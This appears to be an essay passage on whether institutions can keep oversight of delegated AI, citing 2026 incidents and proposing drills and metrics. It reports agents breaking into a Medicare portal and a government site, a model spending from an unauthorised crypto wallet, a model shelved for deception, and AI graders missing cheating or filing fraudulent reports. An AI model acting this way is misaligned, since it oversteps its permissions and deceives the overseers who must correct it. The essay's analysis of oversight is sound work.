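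The delay seems smaller given METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. At that pace, the company could stop all work for six weeks of every year and still advance about 1.8 times as fast as it used to (2 × 46/52).

Competition can also spread good safety practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had persuaded them to join. He says rivals then became much more interested in those practices. He has an interest in believing this, since it justifies running an AI company while warning about AI. But when he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same.

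Amodei still considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. This worry applies most strongly to armies and AI developers. A tax office doesn't compete for taxpayers, so if it can't afford to keep its inspectors, the pressure comes from its budget, which a legislature could increase.

Dependence is the other obstacle, because restoring a lost ability can become too expensive before anything has gone wrong. Imagine that a ministry values the ability to run its benefits system by hand at £6 million. One year after the ministry delegated the work, restoring that ability would cost £1 million. After five years it would cost £5 million, and once nobody was left to teach it, £20 million. Officials who recognise the danger in year four will pay, but if they recognise it only in year ten, they may reasonably decide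 to live with it.

Jedlička's paper supports this part of the reply by describing how early choices become hard to reverse and how people who depend on a technology defend it. One of his examples is the width of railway track. But railways also show that some of these choices are easy to reverse. Over two days in 1886, crews across the American South moved one rail inwards on about 11,500 miles of track so that trains could run through from the North. The companies had agreed on the date and loosened spikes in advance, and the crews knew how to lay track. Without that skill, the companies' agreement would not have been enough.

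### Corrections in 2026

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its task without checking back, as Ray reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). This correction concerned oversight, because users have no chance to object when a model doesn't check back with them. OpenAI made it before the public had used the model.

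OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra but continued the series. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more GPT-6 models the week before. By December, the UK AI Security Institute had tested a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

OpenAI had also begun to publish reports of its agents' misbehaviour. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* appeared on 16 September with six reports, and by mid-October there were 19. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* quotes the company as saying that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer". An analyst quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (2026) welcomed the reports but pointed out that the process was internal and voluntary.

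Most of the 19 incidents happened in May or June, and OpenAI found or disclosed them months later (Forlini, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026). In one, an agent bypassed the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, on 26 June, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that nobody had given it and spent from it to finish a task. OpenAI didn't discover this until September. Both models had questioned in their written reasoning whether the action was ethical, so anyone who read that reasoning could have seen the evidence.

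The hospital case also shows how a failure of oversight can make itself worse. The AI grader marked some of the agent's responses correct and others incorrect, and did not consistently flag the intrusion. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argues that a grader that misses cheating rewards it, so training makes cheating more common. Jedlička's opponents emphasise this kind of feedback.

OpenAI responded by cutting models off from the live internet during training and evaluation, and by extending its monitoring to all of that work. These changes improve its ability to see what its models do. But they add checks without returning any work to people, and some of the checkers are AI. On 6 October, one of OpenAI's AI graders tried to upload fraudulent reports about what it had found in an evaluation.

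On 3 November, voters also sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in ten US states, according to a CNBC count that Political Wire cites in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Jedlička says the gradual scenarios omit this kind of mobilisation.

However, opponents mostly complained about electricity bills, water and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Rejecting a data centre doesn't make a town any better at checking what an AI system does, and the company may build it elsewhere. The votes are therefore weak evidence about oversight, though they could help indirectly if they slow the growth of computing power or persuade politicians that regulating AI is popular.

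### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI said it had found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released to parliament.

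| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Before OpenAI recorded the breach | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| Before OpenAI told the agency that runs Medicare | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| Before the prime minister's office knew | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

The first stage is the most worrying for oversight. OpenAI had records of what its agent had done, but found the breach only when it reviewed billions of past training and evaluation runs. It began that review after another of its systems hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). Without the more conspicuous July hack, the June breach might have stayed hidden for longer.

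For the next 29 days, OpenAI failed to disclose what it knew, a kind of delay that a legal deadline could shorten. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating first and should have shared its early findings sooner. It eventually emailed an inbox meant for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that disclosure had taken "way too long", as Kobie reported in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026).

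None of this shows that delegation caused the delay, because organisations were missing intruders long before AI agents existed. The security company Mandiant reported that attackers in the networks it investigated had gone unnoticed for a median of 416 days in 2011, but only 11 days in 2024. Some of that fall came from ransomware gangs, who announce themselves to demand money. The rest suggests that organisations can get much better at noticing attacks when they invest in it.

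The breach also led to a government taskforce and a rapid review, and it strengthened the case for an AI safety law that ministers hope to introduce in 2027. That is a fairly quick response to an attack that did little damage, but it would be far too slow against an attacker who had already gained control of something important.

The corrections made in 2026 contradict the strong form of the premise, that nobody would repair anything. But people mostly made them in response to incidents and visible costs. If an office's staff slowly forget how to work without AI, there may be no incident or visible cost to prompt a correction.

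### Practising without the machine

Aviation regulators have tried to prevent this kind of loss. In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration found an increase in handling errors and urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Practice preserves pilots' ability to take over from the autopilot, but it requires simulator time and, on ordinary flights, some extra work for the crew.

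There is some evidence that practice helps pilots keep their manual flying skills. Matthew Ebbatson and colleagues found in 2010 that airline pilots with more recent manual flying handled an aircraft better in a simulator. In Casner's Boeing 747 experiment, pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse at the thinking that manual flight requires. Both results are correlations, and the second suggests that practice with the controls isn't enough if pilots stop keeping track of the flight.

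Three years after the FAA recommended that airline pilots fly by hand more often, the US Transportation Department's inspector general reported that the agency was poorly placed to tell how often they did. The FAA had not measured whether anyone was following its advice.

The US Naval Academy dropped its course on celestial navigation, finding a ship's position from the sun and stars, in 1998. It brought the subject back in 2015 because an enemy might jam or hack satellite navigation. A sextant usually gives a position to within a mile or two, which is much less accurate than a satellite fix but enough to cross an ocean. Teaching it mainly takes time that students could spend on something else. Its value as a backup is largely untested, since no modern warship is well known to have been saved by it.

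The Navy's return to celestial navigation is better evidence that an institution can recover a skill after 17 years. It had help because the US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching the subject, which its students needed to pass the Coast Guard's licensing exam. Governments could use outside exams in the same way to preserve the skills of auditors or grid engineers, even when those skills seem obsolete.

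A whole organisation can also practise working without its automated systems. In December 2015 hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored power within about six hours. They could do this because the equipment still had manual controls and the crews knew how to use them. When ransomware hit the aluminium company Norsk Hydro in 2019, its staff went back to paper, reportedly with help from retired colleagues who remembered the old methods.

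These were emergencies, so they show that manual backups can work but not that drills improve them. Many organisations rehearse power cuts and cyberattacks, but public examples of drills in which a service runs without its AI are hard to find. Suppose a benefits office handles 1,000 claims a day with AI and 100 without. Working manually one day in every 20 would reduce its output by 900 claims out of 20,000, or 4.5 per cent, but staff would keep some skill and managers would learn how fast the queue would grow if they had to switch the system off.

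That knowledge matters for resistance as well as recovery. An official is more likely to turn off a suspicious system if she knows the office can get through the following week without it. But the drill wouldn't make her any more willing to defy a president.

### Government experts and separate suppliers

A government with its own technical staff can still judge a system without relying on its maker. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, confirmed the flaw in its portal five days after OpenAI's email, with help from its own security testers. Its staff had missed the intrusion in June, but they could check it themselves once they had a lead. The UK AI Security Institute gives Britain a similar ability to judge advanced models.

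Experts like these are expensive because AI companies want them too. Governments can also lose them quickly. In March 2025 the US government closed 18F, a unit of technologists who built and repaired software for federal agencies. Hiring on merit would not have protected them, since the government abolished the whole unit.

If an organisation buys safeguards from several independent suppliers, one may still work when another fails. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines and hospitals around the world. Organisations that used other security software mostly kept working. Using several suppliers requires extra contracts and training, and the systems may not work well together.

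Systems from different suppliers can still have the same faults. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program separately, then ran a million tests on each version. The versions failed on the same tests far more often than they would have if their faults had been independent, apparently because people find the same parts of a problem difficult. AI models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, on one set of test questions, two models that both answered wrongly gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. A government that buys three models should therefore test whether they fail together before counting them as three separate safeguards.

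### Measuring the loss

A direct test can reveal weaknesses in a basic skill that an organization has stopped paying attention to, as the US Navy found. In 2003 it replaced months of classroom training for new ship's officers with computer disks to study at sea. In the summer of 2017 two of its destroyers collided with merchant ships, killing 17 sailors. Overwork and staff shortages also contributed. The Navy then tested 164 junior officers who were qualified to take charge of a ship's bridge, which it could have done in 2010. Only 27 completed the test with no concerns about their performance, and there were significant concerns about 29.

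A government that wanted earlier warning about AI could track signs like these:

| Sign | What it would reveal | Who collects it now |
|---|---|---|
| Share of normal work that staff can do in a day without AI | Whether they could afford to switch the system off | Hardly anyone; banks test recovery from IT failures, but mostly by restoring the systems |
| Share of AI decisions that a person can reconstruct from the records | Whether people can still judge the system's work | No known public figures |
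| Share of planted errors that reviewers catch | Whether reviewers are skilled and paying attention | Airport security does this with false images of weapons; rare for AI |
| Days before a company discovers and discloses an incident | Whether people can see what agents do | Some companies, voluntarily |
| Number of people who must agree to a payment or order | How many people could refuse | No known public figures |
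| Number and age of qualified experts | Whether the next generation is learning | Licensed professions, such as medicine |
| Share of vital services that rely on one AI model | The risk of correlated failure | EU banks must register their technology suppliers; few others do |

Governments mostly collect information that is easier to gather than evidence of lost oversight. Services Australia's *How we use Artificial Intelligence* describes tasks such as checking whether uploaded documents have missing pages, but a list of uses can't show whether staff could still do the work themselves. The AI Incident Database, an independent register, has an entry for the Medicare breach, but it can only include incidents that somebody has discovered. In the toy model, resistance fell by a third before there was any attack to record.

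Auditors could do more because they already have access to the records. When the Australian National Audit Office examined the health department's use of AI, it counted eight potential cases of fraud or non-compliance that an AI model had helped to find. The department identified 3,779 cases of Medicare fraud and non-compliance in 2024–25. The two figures may not cover the same period, but they suggest that people and older methods still did nearly all of this work. If an auditor repeated the count every year, parliament could see any shift towards AI. The auditor could also pick 100 of the AI model's decisions and ask staff to explain them from the files.

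Planting errors would be the most direct way to test reviewers, and it would be fairly easy. If reviewers caught 40 out of 50, their true detection rate would probably lie within about 11 percentage points of 80 per cent. That is precise enough to reveal a collapse in attention, but not a slow decline from one year to the next. Some of the planted errors would also have to look deliberate.

Managers could game any of these measures once their careers depended on the results. An office might schedule its manual day for the quietest week of the year or keep a few veterans on hand for the audit. Unannounced tests would make this harder.

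Willingness to refuse is much harder to measure than skill. Organizers could include an unlawful order in an exercise and record who questioned it, but officials who suspected the order was a test would risk nothing by refusing. The captain near the presidential palace had to choose between his oath and his fear of ending up on the losing side, and no drill can safely reproduce that choice.
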